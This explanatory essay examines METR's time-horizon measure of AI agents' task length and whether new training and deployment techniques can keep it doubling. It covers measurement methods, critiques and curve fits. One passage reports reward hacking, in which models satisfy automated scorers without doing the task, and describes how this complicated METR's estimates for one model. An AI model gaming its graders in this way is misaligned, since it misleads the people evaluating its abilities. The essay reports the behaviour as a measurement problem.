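# Can new training and deployment techniques keep the length of tasks AI agents complete growing exponentially?

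## What task length measures and what is in dispute

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It reads instructions, runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it submits its work or gives up. In 2019 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person a few seconds, and today's best can complete some that take many hours. The usual measure of this growth is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, normally 50%.

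METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the best time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay of early 2026, estimates that it has doubled roughly every 3.5 months since 2024. Much of that faster growth came from new ways of training and running models, and people who accept the same data disagree about whether enough further improvements remain to sustain it.

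### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people to complete. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and gives them the same instructions and tools that the models will get. It pays them bonuses for finishing and for finishing fast. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. Where METR has no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate.

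David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, gives examples of short and long tasks in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Identifying which of a few files probably contains a password takes seconds. Writing a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings (the numbers it uses to represent words) takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

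Models then attempt the same tasks, several times each, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model METR fits a logistic curve, which runs smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the bracket by as much as going from ten hours to twenty. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half, so h is the 50% horizon.

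Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, was the strongest in the original paper. Kwa and colleagues give it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which together imply a β of about 0.70. At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8, so β(log2 h − log2 t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.70 gives 1.98, so the 80% horizon is almost exactly two halvings below 59 minutes, at about 15 minutes. The curve is symmetrical, so the predicted success rate is 20% at two doublings above 59 minutes, or just under four hours.

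Thomas Kwa points out in a note on the measure's limits (METR, 2026) that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because two numbers describe the whole curve. A model that improves only on very hard tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon.

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

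### What the number leaves out

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours. The most common misreading is that an agent can work unattended for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent that runs for three days has not necessarily shown a three-day horizon. Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace at a given success rate. Because the labour must be serial, METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems, which could be split among a thousand people, as a thousand-hour task. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next fault.

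Task length is also based on how long a newcomer takes, since METR's tasks come without the background knowledge an employee would have. When Kwa and colleagues tried real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The horizon depends on the kind of work, too. Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from company data that the 80% horizon for real research work inside OpenAI and Google is still only minutes long.

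Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, raised a good objection to measuring tasks by time. Multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving an easy differential equation take about equally long for people who can do them, yet the second seems harder. Rein answered that the measure leaves out expertise on purpose. Models could already answer olympiad questions while failing at slightly complicated errands, and METR wanted a scale that would show that weakness.

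The time a task takes humans is a decent measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, using the data to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. It rises fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed that flat stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth in those two years may have required relatively little improvement in ability.

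The trend is fairly robust to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The doubling time could still be off if METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, and the public data cannot rule that out.

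### The techniques

Language models begin with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Making this stage larger was for years the main way to make models better. A technique, for present purposes, is any other change in how a model is trained or run that raises what it can do. The debate often calls these "tricks", which undersells them. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict unseen text after pre-training, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little they changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. Pre-training has been improving again since GPT-5.3, which complicates any attempt to credit the newest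 gains to techniques alone. (The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement.)

Reinforcement learning (RL) has probably mattered most. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades the results, and training makes the choices behind the better attempts more likely. This works best on tasks that a program can grade quickly, such as writing code that must pass tests. RL also gives a model practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues sorted failed runs by cause. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 2 of 32 by o1, which OpenAI had trained with RL to reason. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL.

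In long written reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps and can try and abandon approaches before it commits to an answer. Most of its run-time compute, or inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses on a task, goes to this writing. Using more of it can raise the success rate without retraining. In practice, long reasoning and RL were adopted together, because models learned through RL to use the extra reasoning well.

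A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop so it can act. METR's basic scaffold let models run Python code and system commands, and trimmed the history when it grew too long. Better scaffolds add features such as web search or a step where the model must test its work before submitting it.

The trimming reflects a limit on how much text a model can read at once, which long tasks exceed. Context compaction summarises the agent's earlier work so that it can carry on. Other forms of memory let it keep notes in files and look them up. The agent loses any detail the summary omits unless it wrote that detail down elsewhere.

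Developers also run several agents at once. One agent may divide a job among others, or many may attempt the same job while a checker picks the best result. Under METR's definition, dividing a job lengthens the horizon only if its parts depend on one another, because work that splits easily does not count as one long task.

Developers train agents in RL environments, each consisting of a task, a simulated workplace and a scorer. They can build these in bulk, for instance from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public code. Models learn more from more varied and realistic environments, but such environments also make the models' abilities harder to measure. As Kwa observes, anything that a program can grade can serve as an RL environment, so METR has to write tasks more realistic than those the companies train on to avoid overstating what the models can do.

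### Succession or exhaustion

On the succession view, every technique follows an S-curve, with slow gains while people learn to use it, then fast gains, then small ones. A new technique is usually climbing by the time an old one flattens, so task length keeps growing exponentially even though the gains from any single technique do not. Diminishing returns to RL, for example, would not necessarily slow the overall growth. Yoshua Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give this view some support in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They note that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs, and take this as a sign that further clever techniques are still to be found.

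Holders of the exhaustion view draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same low-compute gains. A technique that starts at a tiny scale can grow very fast for a while because the growth takes almost no compute, but a developer can do this only once per technique. Suppose that pre-training takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 1. Multiplying RL by ten adds 9% to the total. Multiplying it by ten again less than doubles the total. The third tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five, and from then on RL can grow only as fast as the company's supply of chips. The same applies to run-time compute, which rose from very little towards the most that customers will pay for.

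*METR Time Horizons* applied this reasoning to the trend and forecast a return to doublings about every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable share of compute. The essay acknowledges that this forecast could be wrong, since better scaffolds or models that keep learning while they work could sustain or increase the pace.

In this form, the exhaustion view is quite modest. It allows for steady progress and new techniques, but holds that techniques that can be scaled up as far and as inexpensively as RL could in 2024 will not keep arriving on schedule. For the succession view to be right, new techniques must bring large enough gains, and arrive soon enough, to keep task length growing exponentially.

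### What it would take to sustain the pace

If horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. A 16-hour horizon would reach 128 hours after one year, about three quarters of a 167-hour working month, and 1,024 hours after two years, about six months of work. At the older seven-month doubling time, it would reach about 52 hours after one year and 172 after two.

Even a very good technique, one that multiplies the horizon by eight before its gains stop, would sustain the fast pace for only one year. The next year would need another eightfold gain, whether from a new technique, several smaller ones, or larger pre-training runs. With a smaller total gain, the horizon would still grow, but more slowly.

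It is also hard to tell from one model which path the field is on. The two paces differ by a factor of only about 2.4 after a year, while METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 11. METR had few long tasks to test with. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and by May it was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

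## The measured record from 2019 to late 2026

METR's series begins with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks of about 30 seconds (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR never retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on its newer tasks, partly because these models would need a substantially different scaffold. The record for 2019 to 2022 therefore comes from three models tested only on the original tasks. The record includes many more models from GPT-4 onwards, and METR has measured several of them twice.

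| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
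| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 (on METR's chart from May) | about 16 h | at the limit of METR's tasks |

The values from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 are METR's January 2026 estimates. They predate METR's March correction, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 4 hours 16 minutes. The value for Opus 4.6 is the one Lee quoted in April, after the correction, so the table may understate the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The value for Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* and was the last point on METR's chart before the November update.

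### How fast the horizon has doubled

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the best horizons over time, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. The later the line starts, the faster the pace. This is what METR found with its original tasks and with the larger suite of January 2026 (95% intervals in brackets, where METR gave them):

| Models since | Original suite, 170 tasks | January 2026 suite, 228 tasks |
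|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old values for the three earliest models |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year. At 131 days the yearly factor is about 7, and at 89 days it is about 17. *METR Time Horizons* estimates roughly tenfold growth a year, which is lower than 17. Some caution seems right, since METR gave no uncertainty interval for its since-2024 figures, and a trend fitted to barely two years of models should have a wide one.

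The speed-up appears on both suites, so the new tasks did not create it, but they did make it look bigger. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Though neither model had changed, GPT-4's horizon fell by 35%, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. A line drawn between the two models implies a doubling every 187 days with the old values and every 148 days with the new ones.

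METR also switched to different testing software that month, but this explains little of the change. When it ran three models on the new tasks in both systems, the horizons were almost the same. For example, o3 got 116 minutes in one and 119 in the other. The change came mostly from the tasks, along with some random variation between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it admits it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall, and it may well be. Still, a reasonable revision of the test shortened the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth, so the 89-day figure may also depend on the choice of tasks.

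### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails to place it on the scale. The suite has been running out of tasks that the best models usually fail. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little to set an upper limit on its horizon. The intervals in the table show this. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the top of the interval is 1.8 times the estimate and the bottom is about half of it. For Opus 4.6, the bottom is a bit under half the estimate, but the top is 5.5 times the estimate.

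An interval of 5 to 66 hours covers 3.7 doublings, which is 11 months of progress at the 89-day pace and two years at the 196-day pace. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is clearly better than its predecessors but that nobody can say by how much, so the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. That argument is fair for those few months but less persuasive for the speed-up since 2024, which already appeared in the January data, before METR had tested Opus 4.6.

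Running each model more often on the same tasks would add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model gets the same result on all its attempts at a task 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if every attempt were an independent draw from METR's fitted curve. A model usually either can or can't do a particular task, so later attempts mostly repeat the first few results. Only more tasks would add much information, and just 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more.

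METR measured human completion times for only five of those 31 tasks and used estimates for the other 26. Across the whole suite, only 29% of tasks rely on an expert's estimate. The human times are therefore least reliable at the task lengths where the newest models' horizons lie. If the experts had overestimated the long tasks by a factor of two, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about six hours instead of 12. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon would have doubled 6.7 times instead of 7.7, and the average doubling time over those 35 months would be 5.2 months instead of 4.6. Correcting an error of that size would noticeably slow the measured trend but leave most of the growth in place.

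The shape of the fitted curve also makes the horizon less certain. METR first gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first is more than ten times the second, compared with about four times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the newer model's success rate falls much more gradually as tasks get longer. This means a small error in the success rate makes a large error in the horizon. Raising the success rate around the middle of the curve by ten percentage points would double Opus 4.5's horizon but lengthen Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by only about half.

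Three of the 31 long tasks are enough to make a difference of ten percentage points, which is why cheating has become a real problem for the measure. Because a program scores each attempt, a model can sometimes satisfy the program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR removed or rewrote some tasks in January partly because they made this easy. When METR catches a model cheating, it has to decide whether to count the attempt as a failure, accept the score or leave the attempt out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of mid-2026, these choices produced three different horizons. None is obviously right, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and there is no way to tell from the attempt.

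### The November 2026 update

METR's *February 2026 progress report* noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that METR would have to build new, longer ones. METR then built Time Horizon 2 (TH2), the task suite used for the 20 November update. It bases the difficulty of TH2's longer tasks on both estimates and timed attempts by people. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models, so the results exclude any stronger models that companies keep for their own use.

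The update puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the result as continued exponential growth in some capabilities, while models remain weaker on work that calls for judgment. (It also attributes a four-month doubling to METR's original chart. That chart showed seven months, and the faster figure describes later models.)

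A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between METR's January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. The difference from the since-2024 figure of 89 days doesn't establish a slowdown, because the January revision alone had moved that figure by 20 days. METR changed the tasks again, this time to include much longer ones, and the horizon still appears to double about every three to four months, much faster than the older estimate of seven months. This suggests that the fast pace was not a quirk of the January suite.

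Even with the new result, errors in the estimates could affect the newest models most, because the longest tasks are the most expensive to time. MIT Technology Review asked the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor about the update. He welcomed the move towards more creative tests but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Does every doubling mean the same thing?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which breaks that assumption and could greatly affect the apparent acceleration. Judging whether it does requires knowing how they separated difficulty from time.

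They used item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised school tests. It gives each model an ability, α, and each task a difficulty, θ, and estimates both from who succeeded at what. With P as the chance of success:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − βθ

θ = f(log2 t) + family effect + task effect

The function f converts human time, t, into difficulty for AI. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend but never slope downwards. The other terms in θ allow a single task, or a family of similar tasks, to be easier or harder than expected for its length.

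To test this, they repeatedly fitted their models to about four fifths of METR's 79 task families and predicted the results on the rest. For comparison, they used a simpler version of METR's curve that gives all AI models the same slope and mostly predicted better than the published version. Both of their models beat this simpler curve on all 12 scores. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the corrected horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The old and new methods nearly agree for the strongest AI models.

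In principle, the horizon could rise sharply while the best models crossed a flat stretch, even if their ability improved at a steady rate. A trend line that starts in 2024 would include this rise, because GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May, had a horizon of about five or six minutes, well inside the stretch.

The published trend seems to avoid this problem because METR's method draws a straight line through the bend, so its horizons do not jump the way corrected horizons would. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores and compared them with METR's horizons. The two series were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 and a typical gap of about 6% of the spread in the series. METR's chart is therefore very nearly a chart of ability labeled in hours, and if it shows an acceleration, ability on these tasks accelerated too.

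So the flat stretch is mainly a reason not to take the horizons from 2023 and 2024 literally. It is doubtful that a model with a published horizon of 10 minutes completed half of all 10-minute tasks. The suspicion that growth in those years took little improvement in the models applies more to corrected horizons than to METR's published ones. The flat stretch has little bearing on 2025 and 2026, when the best models' horizons rose from one hour to 12 or more, entirely above it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

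Their analysis is more worrying for the future. METR's older tasks stop at about 30 hours, and there is no particular reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily beyond that. A month-long task may not be much harder for an AI than a three-day one, because it consists of more of the same kind of work. A modest improvement would then raise horizons from days to a month. Or month-long tasks may require something that shorter ones never test, in which case the horizon would stall while models kept improving. METR's standard curve would not show either pattern, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend plotting difficulty against human time whenever someone adds longer tasks, advice that applies directly to TH2.

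Gregory Lewis goes further in *General capability* (2026), arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does, so it makes no sense to ask whether capability as such is growing exponentially. He may be right about capability in general. The ability scores above do not refute him, because equal steps on that scale are equal changes in the log-odds of success, which is a convenient definition of "better" but not the only possible one. His argument has less force against a claim about task length, because hours do have equal steps. One can ask whether the number of hours keeps doubling without claiming that each doubling makes a model smarter by the same amount. But the claim does require that how long a task takes humans continues to predict whether models can do it.

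### Objections to the tasks and the testers

In *Against the METR graph*, the harshest published criticism, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are so contrived, and its group of human testers so small and biased, that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of his case about the tasks comes from METR's own paper, which lists systematic differences between the tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource or have severe consequences for a single mistake.

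METR does not deny any of this, but one of the paper's authors has argued that its central findings withstand the criticism, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. That depends on the finding. If the real tasks AI can complete are, say, a tenth as long as the test tasks it can complete, METR's horizons are ten times too long as a guide to real work, but its doubling time is still right. The doubling time is wrong only if that gap changes. The gap could well widen, because a two-minute test task probably resembles two minutes of real work much more closely than a two-week test task resembles two weeks in a real company, with its colleagues and changing plans. Naam claims that such a gap is growing. If he is right, METR has correctly measured growth on its own tasks, but the length of real tasks AI can complete is growing more slowly.

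The same distinction applies to the complaint about the testers. METR typically has only about four human attempts per task, and people recruited through a research group's contacts may be unusually quick. An independent reanalysis by ErnestScribbler estimated that a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, which is a good reason not to take any single horizon too literally. But this error would not change the doubling time, because it multiplies all the horizons by the same number. The ordinary uncertainty in the human times widened the models' intervals by only 14%.

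Critics have also objected to the number of tasks. The Decoder, citing the researcher Shashwat Goel, relays the complaint that the test "only covers 14 samples". METR had 170 tasks at the time, but only 14 took people eight hours or more, so the complaint is fair only for the long tasks, which limit how long a horizon METR can measure. METR said that the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval, more than 20 hours, was probably noise from too little data. It responded by adding tasks, and with the January suite the upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

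In July 2025 METR's Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng examined how far the trend extends beyond software by comparing time horizons across nine benchmarks from different fields. The comparison is now a dated guide to what models can do, but it exposed a limit of the measure. On questions about videos, as Nguyen and Fithian recount, the time a person needed was only weakly related to whether a model succeeded, and METR doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. In April 2026 Matthias Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak link across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Models can still improve quickly at such work. But if length does not predict success, no task length marks the point where a model starts to fail, and a doubling time for that work would mean very little.

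## One exponential or a series of S-curves

The measured curve doesn't show whether growth is about to level off, because an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it is well on its way to its ceiling. This makes it harder to choose between the succession and exhaustion views.

Suppose that two time horizons start at 1 minute and double every four months. One is a true exponential. The other is an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours:

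h(n) = 1000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−n))

Here n is the number of four-month periods since the start.

| Periods | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 min | 16 min |
| 6 | 64 min | 60 min |
| 8 | 256 min | 204 min |
| 10 | 1,024 min | 506 min |
| 12 | 4,096 min | 804 min |

After two years, or six periods, the curves differ by only 6%. After ten periods, the S-curve reaches half its ceiling. This is its inflection point, where it stops getting steeper. The exponential is then about twice as high, as it would be for any S-curve of this kind that starts far below its ceiling. METR's estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two even for well-measured models, so we can't tell the curves apart from a single horizon before the inflection point. A long series of models makes this easier, unless they all share the same measurement errors.

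Several S-curves in a row are even harder to tell from an exponential. Suppose that each technique multiplies the horizon by 1.6 in its first year, by 4 in its second and by 1.25 in its third, and then adds nothing. If a new technique arrives every year, there is one technique at each of these stages, so the horizon grows by 1.6 × 4 × 1.25 = 8 times a year. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of four months, even though every technique runs out. In the next table the horizon starts at one hour and technique D is the last to arrive.

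| Year | A | B | C | D | Growth in the year | Horizon at year's end | Horizon if techniques keep arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×1.25 | ×4 | ×1.6 | | ×8 | 8 h | 8 h |
| 2 | | ×1.25 | ×4 | ×1.6 | ×8 | 64 h | 64 h |
| 3 | | | ×1.25 | ×4 | ×5 | 320 h | 512 h |
| 4 | | | | ×1.25 | ×1.25 | 400 h | 4,096 h |

No new technique arrives in year 3, but the horizon still grows fivefold, doubling about every five months. METR could easily miss the difference between 320 and 512 hours in its measurements. The slowdown becomes unmistakable only in year 4, when the doubling time rises to about three years. So continued rapid growth is good evidence that techniques arrived on time a year or two ago, but rather poor evidence that the next one is coming.

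Real techniques also differ in how much they lengthen the tasks agents can complete. One with a small effect would slow the trend for a while, and one with an unusually large effect would look like an acceleration, which is one possible explanation for the faster growth in 2024.

### The break in 2024

The most careful test of that acceleration is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It examines four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon; Epoch's own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model; a measure built from several mathematics benchmarks; and one built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test.

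Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The horizons were plotted as logarithms, so a straight line meant exponential growth in hours. One curve consisted of two lines, one for reasoning models (which write out long reasoning before they answer) and one for all other models.

A flexible curve can always be made to fit existing data, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data it had held back. For METR's horizons, it fitted all eight curves to AI models released up to January 2024 and measured each curve's error on later models. It then added the later models one at a time, repeating the test each time. Its main score was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. It also checked whether leaving out individual data points changed which curve performed best, and prepared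 the data in four ways, such as including only record-setting models or only companies' main numbered releases.

Progress had sped up on ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL has not focused on. Epoch AI warns, however, that its analysis might have missed a break in the WeirdML trend because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

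This is strong evidence that something changed in 2024, but weak evidence about how long the change will last. Several of the other fast-growing curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, and they imply very different futures, from a steady fast pace to growth that keeps accelerating. Epoch AI also left S-curves out of the comparison. The slowest candidate was constant progress, and only the curves made of separate lines could slow down. The study was therefore much better suited to detecting an acceleration than an approaching ceiling.

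It also could not show which technique was responsible, because long reasoning, heavier use of RL and more run-time compute all arrived within a few months of one another. An independent analysis on the forum LessWrong tried to narrow this down by dating the break. Its author fitted the record-setting models in METR's data with one straight line and then with two joined at a hinge. The hinged line scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalizes every extra parameter. The author then refitted the hinged line thousands of times, each time dropping a random fifth of the models. Half of these fits put the hinge between late February and early May 2024, though one in twenty put it at the start of 2023 or earlier.

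The date of the speedup doesn't fit well with the simplest explanation, that reasoning models caused it. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and by then several models without long reasoning were already on the faster trend. A commenter suggested that RL on checkable tasks had begun to improve models before long reasoning did, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was already unusually good at software. The author later drew separate trend lines for models with and without written reasoning, this time including models that had set no records, and concluded that reasoning probably was responsible, which agrees with Epoch AI. But the date of the speedup is based on so few models that it could easily be several months off.

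### A curve that levels off

METR fitted an S-curve to its data and found a turning point far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted one to 15 leading models from METR's original data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and found that the turning point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

Much of the difference between the two fits to the same data comes from how they measure error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes for this curve. GPT-2's horizon is only a few seconds, so getting it completely wrong adds almost nothing to the total error, while missing GPT-5's by half an hour adds a lot. The models of 2024 and 2025 therefore determine nearly all of the fit. Their S-curve misses by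 about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18 (root-mean-square error), but METR wasn't trying to minimise that error, and its curve has two adjustable parameters where theirs has three. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice the height it had reached at its turning point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong discussion thread, gives METR's figures for the leading models of that summer as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. Doubling those figures puts the ceiling between three and four hours.

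Later models exceeded the ceiling. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month as the last model in the fit, was 4 hours 49 minutes. METR used its original tasks for this estimate, so its later change of tasks cannot explain the result. The estimate was very uncertain, and its confidence interval included the ceiling. But METR's estimates then rose to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The new tasks lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to only about five or six hours.

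The data happened to end during an apparent slowdown. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, only 1.8 times that of o3 seven months earlier, so growth for most of 2025 had looked slower than the old seven-month doubling. Noisy measurements of an exponential will sometimes produce lulls like this, and an S-curve fitted at the end of one will tend to put the ceiling just above the latest measurements.

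Ge and colleagues' other model is more interesting, because it describes the succession of techniques directly. It treats the horizon as a product:

h = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without long reasoning, and "reasoning" is how much training for long reasoning adds. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ1 and γ2 are their weights. In the fit, the base curve reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, just as reasoning models were taking over, and the reasoning curve was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026.

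They also prove a result about what happens when S-curves multiply. Take k identical curves with turning points evenly spaced, α apart. Before any of them turns, the product grows exponentially, k times as fast as a single curve. After the last has turned, it levels off. In between, at time x, it is roughly

exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, so it falls by one each time another curve passes its turning point. With five techniques, it drops from five units to four, then to three, and so on. If the stock of techniques is fixed, growth therefore slows gradually over a long period. The growth rate stays constant only if new techniques keep being added, as they were in the first two years of the example above. This is the exhaustion view in mathematical form. The proof does not show that the stock is fixed, and Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge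 whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming.

The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026, when the model starts to flatten, so most of the record can't be used to choose between them. Both seem to have been too low already. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour and doubling every seven months gives about five hours by July 2026, but METR's chart had shown Mythos Preview at about 16 hours since May. METR's November update, which puts the doubling time at 3.6 months, doesn't support a plateau either. But that figure is a slope through many models, so a slowdown that began in July would barely have changed it.

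METR's tasks could create a false plateau. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models neared the top of the test. Its correction that month lowered recent models' horizons more than older models', which by itself made the trend slightly less steep. The first signs of a real ceiling would also appear in the newest models' results, where such choices matter most.

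### A default guess

If the shape of the curve decides so little, the trend's age can still give a rough estimate of how long it will last. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 blog post, replies to people who expect AI progress to level off merely because everything does eventually. It argues that someone who knew nothing else about a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has an s / (T + s) chance of ending in the next s years. Counting from 2019, the trend has lasted about seven years, so it should last about seven more, with a 2 / (7 + 2), or 22%, chance of ending within two.

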